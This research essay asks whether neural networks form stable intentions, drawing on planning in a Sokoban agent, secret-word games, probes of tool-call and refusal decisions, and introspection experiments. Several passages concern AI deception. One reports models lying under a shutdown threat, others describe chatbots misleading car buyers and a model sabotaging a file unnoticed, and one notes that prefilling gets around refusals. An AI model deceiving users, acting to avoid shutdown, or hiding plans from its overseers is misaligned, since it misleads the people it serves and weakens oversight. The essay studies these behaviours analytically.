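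The agent also seems to take extra steps to gain time for planning. It sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. Most loops began in the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to stand still for six steps removed about three quarters of these early loops. The decoded plan also improved about 60 per cent faster during loops than at comparable moments outside them. The researchers think some loops are accidents, but that training encouraged most of them because they delay pushes that the agent couldn't undo.

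Bratman's first reason for having plans is that deliberation takes time. The agent has the same problem on a small scale, because three runs of its layers are often too few to find a good route. Its memory is useful because the agent can use earlier thinking only if the result lasts until the next step.

### How routes grow, fail and compete

Probes show what route the memory contains but not how the network found it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the route without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels and classed 59 as path channels. For example, one channel is highly active at squares from which the agent will push a box down, and another at squares from which it will push one right.

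They used these channels to test whether the network relies on a stored plan or could work out the plan again at each step. They erased what a group of channels had kept from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the board and its other channels. Erasing the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 remaining channels. Erasing only 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3 per cent. The network could therefore recover only part of its plan from the current board.

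A route begins as short segments next to boxes and targets. The network's connections then extend each segment one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two meet. Walls put negative values into the path channels. If a segment runs into a wall, these values travel back along the segment and weaken it, so another turning can replace it. In one level, when the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the planned route went through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped a segment from fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the channels for more distant moves.

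The researchers built a level with two equally good routes to the target, pushing the box down and then right or pushing it right and then down. At first both routes were about equally active at the box's square. But the channels for different directions inhibit each other there, and within two steps the slightly stronger route had shut off the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar structures in four more networks they had trained separately.

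The network usually takes the first route to connect, which is normally the shortest because routes grow at a steady speed. In another level, the researchers preloaded the network's memory with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and then took the longer one. When the long route had three squares to go and the short one two, the network took the short one.

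The researchers still can't explain when the agent stops pushing one box and turns to another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes its plan. As of 2024, they had found no sign that the network compares complete plans by quality, though they had low confidence in this conclusion. Competition between channels selects one route, but not necessarily the better one.

### Which roles the Sokoban agent fills

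Before the box moves, the Sokoban agent represents two possible routes for it, and then one representation suppresses the other. This settles which route to take, and nobody has shown that Claude settles questions this way when it plans rhymes. The representation of the chosen route also controls conduct, since editing it changes what the agent does many steps later.

The evidence for means-end reasoning is stronger here than in any of the language models. The plan is partial at first and the network fills it in. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the channels for the agent's own movements copy the route planned for a box and then add a path for the agent to reach that box. The agent walks to one side of a box because it is going to push the box the other way.

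Filtering is less clear. If two boxes have to cross the same square at different times, the network keeps the later push in a long-term channel, which doesn't compete with the others, and moves it to a short-term channel once the first box has passed. So the network suppresses a rival push for the near future but keeps one that it can carry out later. This resembles the crude filter that the 1988 design allowed for. But Bratman's filter protects a plan because the agent has already adopted it, whereas this network selects the more active route. An established route has an advantage only because it is usually the more active one.

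This also bears on stability, because once a route has won, the network suppresses the alternatives, which should make the chosen route harder to dislodge. The experiment with the two unfinished routes shows that stored work can lead the agent to choose differently than it normally would on the same board. But it didn't test the stability of a chosen route, because neither route had won when the experiment began. There is some evidence against stability, since the agent usually gave up a poor route when the editing stopped, though Bratman would allow this if the better route was obvious. The researchers also point out that their edits changed only one square and left the memory inconsistent, so the agent may never have fully adopted those routes. A better test would let the agent settle on a route and then change the level so that another became slightly shorter. If the agent kept to its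 route while a copy with an erased memory took the new one, its plan would be stable in Bratman's sense.

Bush and colleagues provide some evidence of tracking. They show the agent planning in levels where walls appear and disappear, and it can replace a blocked route with a longer one to the same target. But the targets are visible at every step, and training has given the agent a lasting tendency to push boxes onto them. So although it has to remember its route, it can recover from a setback without remembering what the route was for.

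## Whether a model that says it has picked a secret word has picked one

A person who hosts a game of Hangman chooses a word before the first guess and keeps it until the end. A language model that hosts the game will also say it has thought of a word. If this is true, the model has settled which word to use and its choice is stable, so all its answers should fit that word.

The idea of testing this comes from twenty questions, where one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argued in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot asked to think of an object never commits to one. It makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, and the set of possible objects shrinks as the game goes on. A user can check this by giving up, asking what the object was, and then regenerating the answer. A player who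 had chosen a teapot would say "teapot" both times, but the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

### Copying a game of Hangman

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) turned this check into an experiment. A program asked a model to choose an English word privately and then guessed letters. After four turns, the researchers made several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of five others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word. All five words fitted everything the model had said before the copies were made, and one was the word it had revealed. The model passed if it said yes to that word and no to the other four. No copy included the answers from the others, so a model can pass reliably only if something in the shared conversation already picks out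 one word.

They ran the same test on a medical training exercise in which the model plays a patient with a hidden condition. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

| Game and memory | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, no private memory | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, all earlier reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, short private notes | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
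| Diagnosis, no private memory | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Diagnosis, all earlier reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Diagnosis, short private notes | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

The researchers deleted the reasoning a model had written on earlier turns, so a model without private memory had only the conversation that the user could see. The models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B usually denied every candidate, while GPT-OSS 120B often said yes to several words when it hosted Hangman. Qwen3 32B tended to reveal the medical condition during the conversation, which counted as a failure. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve earlier parts of a conversation, passed at most 14 per cent of Hangman games. They had no secret word to retrieve because the model had never written one in the conversation.

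### Five games of Bulls-and-Cows

In Bulls-and-Cows, the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and scores each guess. If the number is 12345 and the guess is 12385, the host answers "+4", meaning that four digits are right and in the right place. For *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) played five games by voice in November 2026, with ChatGPT as the host. After every answer, a program found which of the 27,216 possible numbers were consistent with all of ChatGPT's answers so far and drew the next guess from those.

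In all five games, ChatGPT said it had picked a number, but its answers began to contradict each other between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the program guessed 73685, ChatGPT answered "+2". When the program asked for the number at the end of each game, ChatGPT invented one in four of the five games, each time contradicting at least four of its own answers. In the other game, it said that it had forgotten.

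Contradictions alone are limited evidence that a model has not picked anything, because a host that has picked a number can still make mistakes in scoring guesses. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o privately choose an object and answer up to 250 questions about properties such as its size and weight. It contradicted itself in 86.5 per cent of games, and still did so in 79 per cent when they told it the object at every step.

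Consistent answers are only weak evidence that a model has picked a word. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that never picks a number and answers each guess as if it had just drawn one at random from those still possible. This host never contradicts itself, and players need 5.92 guesses on average to beat it, the same as against a host that has picked a number. Another simulated host, which gives whichever answer leaves the most numbers possible, is just as consistent, but players need 8.37 guesses on average. So we can't tell from a single consistent game whether the host has picked a number.

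### Why an unwritten choice leaves no trace

For ordinary language models, the way they compute gives a firmer answer than their behaviour, because the text so far fixes the activations and only the sampling is random. Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, write this as

state after t tokens = f(token 1, token 2, …, token t)

where f is the network. It follows that

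I(state; next token | text so far) = 0

which means that someone who knows the text and the network's probabilities for it could not predict the next token any better by also knowing the activations. The cache doesn't change this, because the software could rebuild it from the same tokens.

Suppose a model hosting Hangman has written six blanks, and only "planet" and "rocket" are at all likely to be its word. If asked for the word now, it gives "planet" a probability of 0.6 and "rocket" 0.4. Over 1,000 such games, it will reveal "planet" about 600 times. If 1,000 people each hosted a game and 600 of them had picked "planet", the totals would be the same.

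The difference appears when we copy each game just before the end and ask twice. A human host who has picked a word gives the same answer both times. The model has the same activations in every one of the 1,000 games, so nothing inside it could make one game a "planet" game and another a "rocket" game. Its two answers are separate draws, and they agree with probability

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

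Yes-or-no questions give a similar result. If the model answers yes to "planet" with probability 0.6 in one copy and to "rocket" with probability 0.4 in another, it accepts exactly one of them 52 per cent of the time. It accepts both 24 per cent of the time and denies both another 24 per cent. Accepting both and denying both are among the failures that Baldelli and colleagues observed.

If the model gave "planet" a probability of 0.98, its two answers would agree 96 per cent of the time. At a probability of 1 they would always agree, but then "planet" would be the word in all 1,000 games. A choice the model has not written down can therefore persist only to the extent that the context already determines it.

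Baldelli and colleagues prove a related result about a moment when two words still fit the conversation and the next guess requires a different answer for each. A model that has only the conversation gives the same answer probabilities whichever word is supposed to be the secret, so it can't answer correctly for both. The proof doesn't rule out a host that always plays as if the word were "planet", because this host would answer incorrectly only for words it never uses.

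Fixing the random numbers that the software uses for sampling would make each game repeatable, but it wouldn't mean that the model had picked a word. Jahrens and Martinetz point out that a small change in wording, from "what did you choose?" to "what is your choice?", could still change the answer. Someone who had picked "rocket" would answer "rocket" to both questions.

Models report a choice consistently once it is in the text. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two open models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked for the choice, the models gave answers spread over all ten options. When the text instead stated which option was the secret, the models gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability. When Shkolnikov had an option picked by sampling and added it to the conversation,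 later answers matched it about 99 per cent of the time. Asked for a reason, the models justified whichever option had been sampled. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice existed earlier "deferred commitment".

The text may determine the choice even if a reader cannot recognise it there. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could record its chosen object in code. Jahrens and Martinetz propose placing a random number at the start of each conversation and training the model to tie its choices to that number. The model could then have a different word in each game without writing it down, but the text, which includes the number, would still determine the word.

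### Stability or a repeated disposition

A model that strongly favours one number can look as if it had picked it. Huang and colleagues told 17 models to think of a number from one to ten, then asked in separate copies of the conversation whether it was one, whether it was two, and so on. If a model has picked a number and answers honestly, its probabilities of saying yes must add up to 1. The sum was below 0.05 for eleven of the models. But one version of GPT-4o, with much less random sampling, said yes to seven about 90 per cent of the time and had a sum of 0.985, almost exactly the 1 expected from a real choice.

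The match disappeared when the range changed. With the usual sampling, the same model's sum was 2.18 for numbers from one to three and 0.08 for numbers from one to twenty, whereas a real choice would give a sum of 1 in both cases. People also tend to pick seven, so the model probably favoured it because it is a common answer. The models that hosted Hangman had favourites too, such as "planet" for GPT-OSS 120B and "python" for GPT-OSS 20B, but these didn't help much, and both models usually failed without private memory. To pass, a model needs a favourite strong enough to determine all its answers, including those it gives before anyone asks for the word.

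Researchers can sometimes see such favourites inside a model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, they could read "soccer" from its activations, and when they swapped this for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, candidates ranked in largely the same order in the activations as in the output probabilities. This looks more like a set of ranked favourites than a single choice, and resembles the "rabbit" and "habit" features that were active together in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers made the swap at every position, so the result doesn't show that the model had picked soccer any earlier than the moment it named it.

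The same researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, they could read "orange" from the activations, though neither the instruction nor the sentence contained that word. So an unwritten concept can be active while a model writes about something else, if something in the context prompts it.

Training can also give a model its secret word. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports on 21 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give clues about one particular word without ever using it. The method groups similar activations and ranks words by how closely they match each group. In 17 versions, the hidden word was among the top four for at least one of the groups that training had added. A model trained to hide "gold" will hide it in every conversation, but it didn't pick the word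 during any of the games it plays.

Whether a repeated disposition counts as stability in Bratman's sense depends on what happens when the reasons change. A system that only forms the same preference anew each time would switch as soon as the reasons favoured something else, unlike the man who keeps to his plan for the theatre. Guessing games don't test this, because a guess gives the model hosting the game no reason to prefer a different word.

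A model could have stable intentions even if the text determines its state, because Bratman's theory doesn't require intentions to be random. A traveller who always picks the early train because she likes mornings can still intend to take it, and can still resist reconsidering when something slightly better turns up. Jahrens and Martinetz set a stricter standard for what they call a "thought", which must be hidden information that the visible input does not determine, because they want to separate thoughts from reflexes and biases.

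An experimenter could test for stability by varying when the model receives a piece of information. In one conversation, the context would at first favour one option, and information favouring another would arrive later. In a second conversation, the model would have all the information from the start. If the model chose the first option only in the first conversation, its earlier state would be affecting its choice in the way Bratman describes. This could happen in a transformer because later information never changes the entries already in the cache.

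The derivation does rule out one kind of settling, the arbitrary pick that Bratman's traveller makes between two equally good trains. A model can't make such a pick and keep to it without writing anything down. If the context leaves two options equally attractive, they stay that way until a sampled token favours one.

### What a deceptive plan would need

A model often has less to remember when it lies than when it hosts Hangman. Suppose the used-car chatbot's instructions reward sales and its records list a crash. If these together lead the model to favour hiding the crash on every forward pass, it can mislead the buyer throughout a long conversation without having stored a decision to do so. The details of its false story may be arbitrary, but it has to tell them to the buyer, so once it has written that the car had one careful owner, every later reply can draw on that sentence. The Hangman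 host can't write its word in the conversation, because telling the player the word would end the game.

This kind of disposition can also adapt to the listener. Shanahan and colleagues also use the example of a dishonest car dealer, in their case a chatbot prompted to overcharge. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the chatbot has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. Each conversation gives the chatbot the information it needs to choose its lie. Regenerating an answer many times wouldn't expose the lie, since the answers might hardly vary, but posing as each buyer in turn could.

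In *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026), models played twenty questions with three to five possible objects and had to write down their chosen object on every turn, in a field separate from the answer. The researchers then copied the game, asked about a different object in each copy, and counted it as deception if the model denied every object. No model did this under the ordinary rules. When the researchers also told the models that they would lose if they admitted to their object, and that losing meant immediate shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied every object in 27 per cent of games, Qwen3 235B in 42 per cent, and GPT-4o in none.

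The copies couldn't coordinate, so each denial must have come separately from the same rules and the same threat. A deceptive strategy could persist this way without the model writing it down or storing it. But the score covers only the yes-or-no answers. A model could also have denied every object by writing down a different one in the copy where it was asked about its original choice, which would be cheating at the game but not lying about what it had just written.

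A repeated disposition would not be enough for a plan that depends on an arbitrary secret. Suppose a model intends to sabotage one of ten equally suitable files and to avoid drawing attention to that file beforehand. Unless something in the context singles out a file, the model has to write its choice somewhere or leave the choice open until it acts.

### What private scratchpads change

Many models write reasoning that the user doesn't see, and they can record a secret word there, but the word lasts only if the system keeps that reasoning for the next turn. Baldelli and colleagues saw a word get lost this way when they played Hangman with Gemini 3, which displays a summary of its reasoning. On the first turn, the summary gave the secret word as "GALAXY". When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the new summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered that there was no A.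 The model had chosen a word in its first round of reasoning, but that choice was no longer available in the second.

According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, OpenAI now lets developers carry a model's reasoning over from one turn to the next, and newer Claude models keep it by default. A model with this kind of memory can pick one of two equally good words and stick to it, as the Hangman scores with private memory show. It could keep an arbitrary part of a deceptive plan in the same way, but the plan would then exist as text that the developer may be able to read.

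## Decisions that can be read before the written reasoning starts

A model can keep a choice by writing it into its reasoning, but it may have made the choice before writing any. Bratman's central claim is that intentions shape later deliberation, as when the traveller with a flight home on Sunday works out how to reach the airport. If researchers can read a model's choice from its activations before the reasoning starts, the reasoning might similarly work out how to carry out that choice. It might instead only justify a choice that would have stood without it. Or the model might make the choice during the reasoning, and the early activations might only weakly predict the outcome.

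### Whether to call a tool

Many models can call tools, which are programs such as a weather service, by writing a command in a set format. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied the choice to call a tool in two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used two benchmarks. In When2Call, a model should call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it can't help, depending on the request. Calling a tool is right in about 57 per cent of cases. The other benchmark, drawn from BFCL, mixes simple requests that a tool can meet with requests that no available tool fits.

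The researchers trained probes on the activations just before the first reasoning token to predict whether the model would call a tool. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. Scores fell early in the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by its end. The early reading matched the final one more than 80 per cent of the time.

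The high score at the end is the least informative, because the model is about to write the call. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, show that the answer a model is about to mention can be much easier to read from its activations than its final answer. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and probed its activations just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate it was about to mention 96.6 per cent of the time. Another identified its final answer only 22.1 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 19. When Qwen3-8B answered general-knowledge questions, the order reversed, and its final answer was much easier to read than the option it would mention next, even before it had mentioned any option.

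A probe used before the reasoning starts mostly avoids this problem, since the model's next words will be something like "The user said". But it may be picking up information in the prompt rather than a decision. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, anyone can guess from the prompt that a sensible model won't call it. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene, controls for this with a probe given only the text. Before the reasoning, a probe on the activations scored 0.664 and the text-only control scored 0.631. After the reasoning, the activation probe scored 0.976. When the model had to decide without reasoning, a probe at the same early position scored 0.997. So at least some decisions form while a model reasons, and probing at this early position can work in one setting and fail in another.

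### Steering the choice

To test whether the early state affects the choice, Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the average difference in early activations between cases with and without a tool call. They added this difference to induce calls and subtracted it to suppress them, using 100 new examples for each test. They report that the share of choices changed ranged from 7 to 79 per cent overall. The table shows the percentages at the greatest strength, with reasoning switched on.

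| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

As a control, the researchers steered with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no choices changed. The effect on tool calls is therefore specific to the direction they had found.

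Steering often made the reasoning longer. When the researchers steered Qwen3-4B away from tool calls on When2Call, its average reasoning grew from 537 to 741 tokens where the choice changed and from 208 to 477 where it didn't. When they steered it toward tool calls, its reasoning grew from 420 to 735 tokens where the choice changed and stayed at about 157 where it didn't. In most of these comparisons, the unchanged choices had needed much less reasoning before steering, so steering was probably least effective where the request left little doubt.

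Reasoning didn't protect Qwen3-4B from steering. With reasoning switched off, the same steering suppressed only 18 per cent of its calls on When2Call and induced 29 per cent. This difference would be surprising if the early state had already fixed the choice. But the researchers applied the vector both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote, so longer reasoning also meant more steering. The experiment therefore shows that the direction affects the choice at some point, but not that a state formed before the reasoning lasted through it. The rhyme experiments could show this kind of persistence by changing a single token.

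Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, intervened at a single position, the last token of the prompt. They used pairs of coding requests in which changing one verb, such as "write" to "discuss", stopped Qwen3-8B from calling a tool. Adding one vector at that position induced a call in every test request that had not led to one, and subtracting it prevented the call in every test request that had. The vector therefore controls conduct. But reasoning was switched off and the call would have started with the next token, so there was no deliberation for the vector to shape, and it could be an executive representation.

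Gong and colleagues also found that the instructions around a request create a strong default toward calling a tool. The average probability of a call was about 85 per cent with a neutral verb and below 1 per cent with verbs like "discuss". Verbs like "discuss" activate features that suppress the default, while verbs like "write" mostly don't affect it. A probe that predicts a tool call may therefore sometimes be detecting only that nothing has suppressed this default, rather than a choice among several options.

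### Answers formed early

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for a model's answer to a question before it starts writing out its reasoning. They gave five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about someone with an iPhone at Iwo Jima contains an anachronism. These models can write out their reasoning when asked, but they were not trained as reasoning models.

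At the last token before the reasoning, probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. They did worst on logic puzzles, with scores from 0.69 to 0.88, and reasoning helped the models most on these puzzles. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 65.4 per cent right without reasoning and 89.6 per cent with it. The models seem to answer easy questions at once and work out harder ones in writing.

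When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20 per cent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations. When they replaced it with reasoning that implied the opposite answer, 52 to 78 per cent of answers about anachronisms changed, although the models hardly needed reasoning for those questions. Cox and colleagues call the early answer "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn it.

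They then steered the models towards the opposite answer along the probe's direction, and compared the effect with that of random vectors of the same length at right angles to it. This control matters because any strong steering can damage a model's reasoning, and a model that is only guessing would change half its answers. The random vectors flipped many answers, generally levelling off near 50 per cent. The probe's direction flipped more in every combination, and its advantage was clearest in the two largest models.

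Some of the flipped answers came with a false premise that supported them, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others contradicted true premises. One model noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then judged it implausible that limes were the cheapest. Cox and colleagues call the first pattern confabulation and the second non-entailment. In a random sample of 200 flipped answers, another model acting as judge found confabulation alone in 47, non-entailment alone in 40, and both in 108. Those 108 answers, more than half of the sample, are better evidence of poor reasoning than of skilful justification.

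Cox and colleagues also caution that they steered at every token of the reply, including those that state the answer. The steering may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no" at the end, without changing an earlier decision. The limes example would look the same in either case. They suggest testing this by stopping the steering before the final answer. In GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, the early answer was much harder to read on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even on that task.

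### A decision to act and a belief about the answer

An early answer about whether a sentence contains an anachronism is closer to a belief than to an intention, because the correct answer doesn't depend on what the model decides. The model ought to give up such an answer when the evidence turns against it, so it is no defect that the models abandoned their answers easily. A decision to call a tool is neither true nor false, and it can be sensible to keep to it when the reasons shift slightly, as with Bratman's theatregoer. Abandoning that kind of decision just as easily would count against its stability.

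The contents of the early states support this reading. When Cox and colleagues translated the probe directions into the models' vocabularies, the closest words were often about the subject matter. For anachronisms in Gemma 2 9B, "impossible" was one of the closest words. The direction seems to represent something about the sentence being judged, and the answer follows from that.

A state that predicts a tool call could also be a belief, for example that the request needs a tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, separated the need for a tool from the choice to call one. They recorded which tasks each of six models failed without tools, and trained probes to predict these failures from the model's activations before it replied. The probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96. The models still called tools they didn't need. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls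 on 750 easy tasks, most of which models can solve without tools. On ordinary requests, the need for a tool and the decision to call one usually occur together, so a probe for one would be hard to distinguish from a probe for the other. Researchers could tell them apart on tasks where a model regularly calls a tool it doesn't need.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured beliefs and preferences in the same decisions. gpt-oss-20b had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid, reasoning before each step. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a direction. In separate runs from the same points, they asked it about its surroundings. The preferred direction changed in 682 cases, but the correctness of any of the six answers about the surroundings changed in only 14 of them. The researchers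 also describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall it had correctly reported. The answers may not have captured the beliefs that guided the model, but these results are hard to explain if its preferences simply followed from its beliefs about its surroundings.

### Following a choice through the reasoning

Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, tracked the probability of a behaviour from one sentence of reasoning to the next. They tested four reasoning models on six behaviours, including helping with harmful requests and siding with a user who was in the wrong. They sampled ten responses to each prompt, and both outcomes appeared for between 23 and 88 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the behaviour. When all ten responses had the same outcome, they consider the choice effectively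 made before the reasoning. With only ten responses, though, a model that favoured one outcome nine times in ten would still produce it all ten times on about 35 per cent of such prompts.

The researchers cut responses after each sentence and had the model finish each shortened version at least ten times. They took the share of completions that showed the behaviour as its probability at that point. For one harmful request, the model had a 70 per cent probability of helping after an opening sentence that began with "Okay" and a 40 per cent probability after one that began with "Alright". If the choice of opening can make this much difference, the model had not settled whether to help when it started to write.

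Probes on the activations at the end of each sentence identified the likelier outcome with 64 to 91 per cent accuracy. Other probes, trained to recognise a behaviour in finished answers, were much worse at predicting it during the reasoning. Kortukov and colleagues suggest that the predictive features capture "the model's intentions". On Bratman's theory, predicting an outcome isn't enough to make a state an intention, since a marathon runner can expect to wear down her sneakers without intending to.

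The same researchers also changed behaviour without editing any activations. At each step, they sampled ten possible sentences from the model and kept the one that their probe rated most or least likely to lead to the behaviour. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally helped with 70.2 per cent of the harmful requests. Selecting sentences lowered this to 29 per cent or raised it to 89.5 per cent. In many cases, then, the model's decision could still change while it reasoned, and selecting among its own sampled sentences was enough to change it in either direction.

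Refusals can also become fixed quite early. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, could predict at the first reasoning token whether four models would refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. They also cut the reasoning short at several points, sampled eight final responses from each shortened version, and measured how much the outcomes varied:

variation = 4q(1 − q)

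Here q is the share of refusals. The variation is 0 if all eight responses agree and 1 if they split evenly. After a fifth of the reasoning, the average variation was already below 0.2, which is roughly the value for a 95 to 5 split. This is compatible with Kortukov and colleagues' findings, because a choice can be open at the first sentence and settled soon afterwards.

The models' written reasoning continued as if the choice were still open. Ri and colleagues looked for places where the reasoning switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. In about 74 per cent of these, at least 95 per cent of sampled responses already made the same choice. Filtering, as Bratman describes it, should prevent such switching, because someone who has settled on refusing normally stops considering how to help.

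In the grid study, the preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model stated its choice in words, the preference had stopped changing a median of 523 tokens before the statement. This isn't yet stability in Bratman's sense, because Okcu and colleagues defined the point of commitment as the earliest one after which the preference never changed, so every commitment lasted by definition.

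They came closer to testing stability when they inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. If the model gave its eventual action a probability below 70 per cent, its preference always switched. If the probability was 95 per cent or more, the preference switched 62.5 per cent of the time. A strong preference therefore made the model less likely to switch, but a well-founded belief about which direction was best would have the same effect.

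### Reasoning about how and reasoning about whether

If an early state is an intention to call a tool, the reasoning that follows should take the call as given and work out how to make it, whereas reasoning that justifies the decision afterwards would argue that calling the tool is right. In both cases the final decision matches the early state, so probes that measure this match can't tell the two apart.

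Esakkiraja and colleagues give an example that looks like means-end reasoning. A user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and before Qwen3-4B had written anything, the probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.9992. The model then chose the right search function, filled in the city and the unisex option, and made the call without discussing whether to search. But the request was so clear that a model with no early commitment could easily have written the same thing. When the researchers steered against the call, the model wrote almost three times as much and ended by asking for more information. It wrote that the city might need a state, which reads more like a reason found to justify not calling.

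Two other models judged how steering had changed the reasoning. They agreed on a category for 58 of the calls that the researchers induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and for 53 of these they chose "confabulated support". This category covers invented facts and user wishes, but also invented values for a tool's settings. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the model had only a volume control. It suggested that the user might mean the volume control, which is a justification, and set the volume to 100, which any model that had to call the tool would need to do in some form. The count of 53 therefore combines justifications for a call with steps needed to make it.

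The grid study has a related limitation. After the preferred direction became stable, activation patterns that the researchers associated with solving the problem and consolidating an action became more common, and those associated with reading the grid became rarer. We would expect roughly this change if a choice had begun to frame the reasoning. But moving one square left requires no further means, so the second half of the reasoning can't have been about how to do it. The model may have been checking its choice, justifying it or planning the rest of the route.

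A better test would use a choice that leaves the model with work to do. Suppose a user wants a comparison of rainfall in five cities, and a model can either query a weather service or estimate the figures from memory. Researchers would pick requests on which the model chooses each method about half the time, then steer it towards the weather service only at the last token before the reasoning. If this had no effect on the final choice, the early state would be at most a hint. That may be true of gpt-oss-20b. Okcu and colleagues steered up to twelve tokens of its reasoning and produced the intended action in only 3.6 per cent of cases, no more than with a random direction.

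If the choice did change, the reasoning would show what kind of state had changed it. If it was an early intention to use the service, the model should soon turn to the names of weather stations, the dates and the order of the queries, and stop trying to recall figures. It should try another query if one failed, and keep its choice even if late information slightly favoured memory. If it was an early belief that the service was more accurate, that belief should weaken as soon as the model learned that the service's data were out of date. If the model was merely justifying the choice, it would write about why live data are better and do little to prepare the queries.

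The researchers could then delete the reasoning, as Cox and colleagues did, and have the model act immediately. It might still choose the weather service in either case, though its queries should contain more mistakes if it had been using the reasoning to work out the means, but not if it had used the reasoning only to defend the choice.

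## Whether a model can tell which of its words it meant

Researchers can use probes and steering to learn about a model's choices. With people, it is usually easier to ask. If a woman asks for the salt and her husband wonders whether she meant the sugar, she can normally tell him at once. Some philosophers think that acting intentionally involves this kind of knowledge. If intentions in general require it, a state in a network could play every role Bratman gives intentions and still not be one, because the model couldn't tell that it had that state.

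### An inserted word

Users can write part of a language model's reply and have the model continue from there. This technique, called prefilling, is a common way to get around a refusal. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) used prefilling to test whether Claude models can distinguish words they meant from words someone else inserted.

Lindsey showed models a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word they thought about when reading it. Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", in place of their answer, then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically called it an accident.

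Lindsey then repeated the question after adding a vector for the inserted word to the model's activations at the tokens of the sentence:

vector for "bread" = activations just before a reply to "Tell me about bread" − average of such activations for 100 other words

The vector comes from a point where the model is about to talk about bread, so adding it might imitate the state of a model that was going to say "bread". The visible conversation stays the same, but when the model answers the question about its reply, it can use stored keys and values that now carry some information about bread. With this change, Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident significantly less often.

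The comparison used 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and another Claude model judged the answers. Injecting a different, randomly chosen word controlled for the mere presence of an intervention. Injecting the right word only at the later question didn't have a similar effect, so the information had to be present before the inserted reply. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still repeat the sentence word for word under the same injections. The effect was strongest slightly more than halfway through the model's layers.

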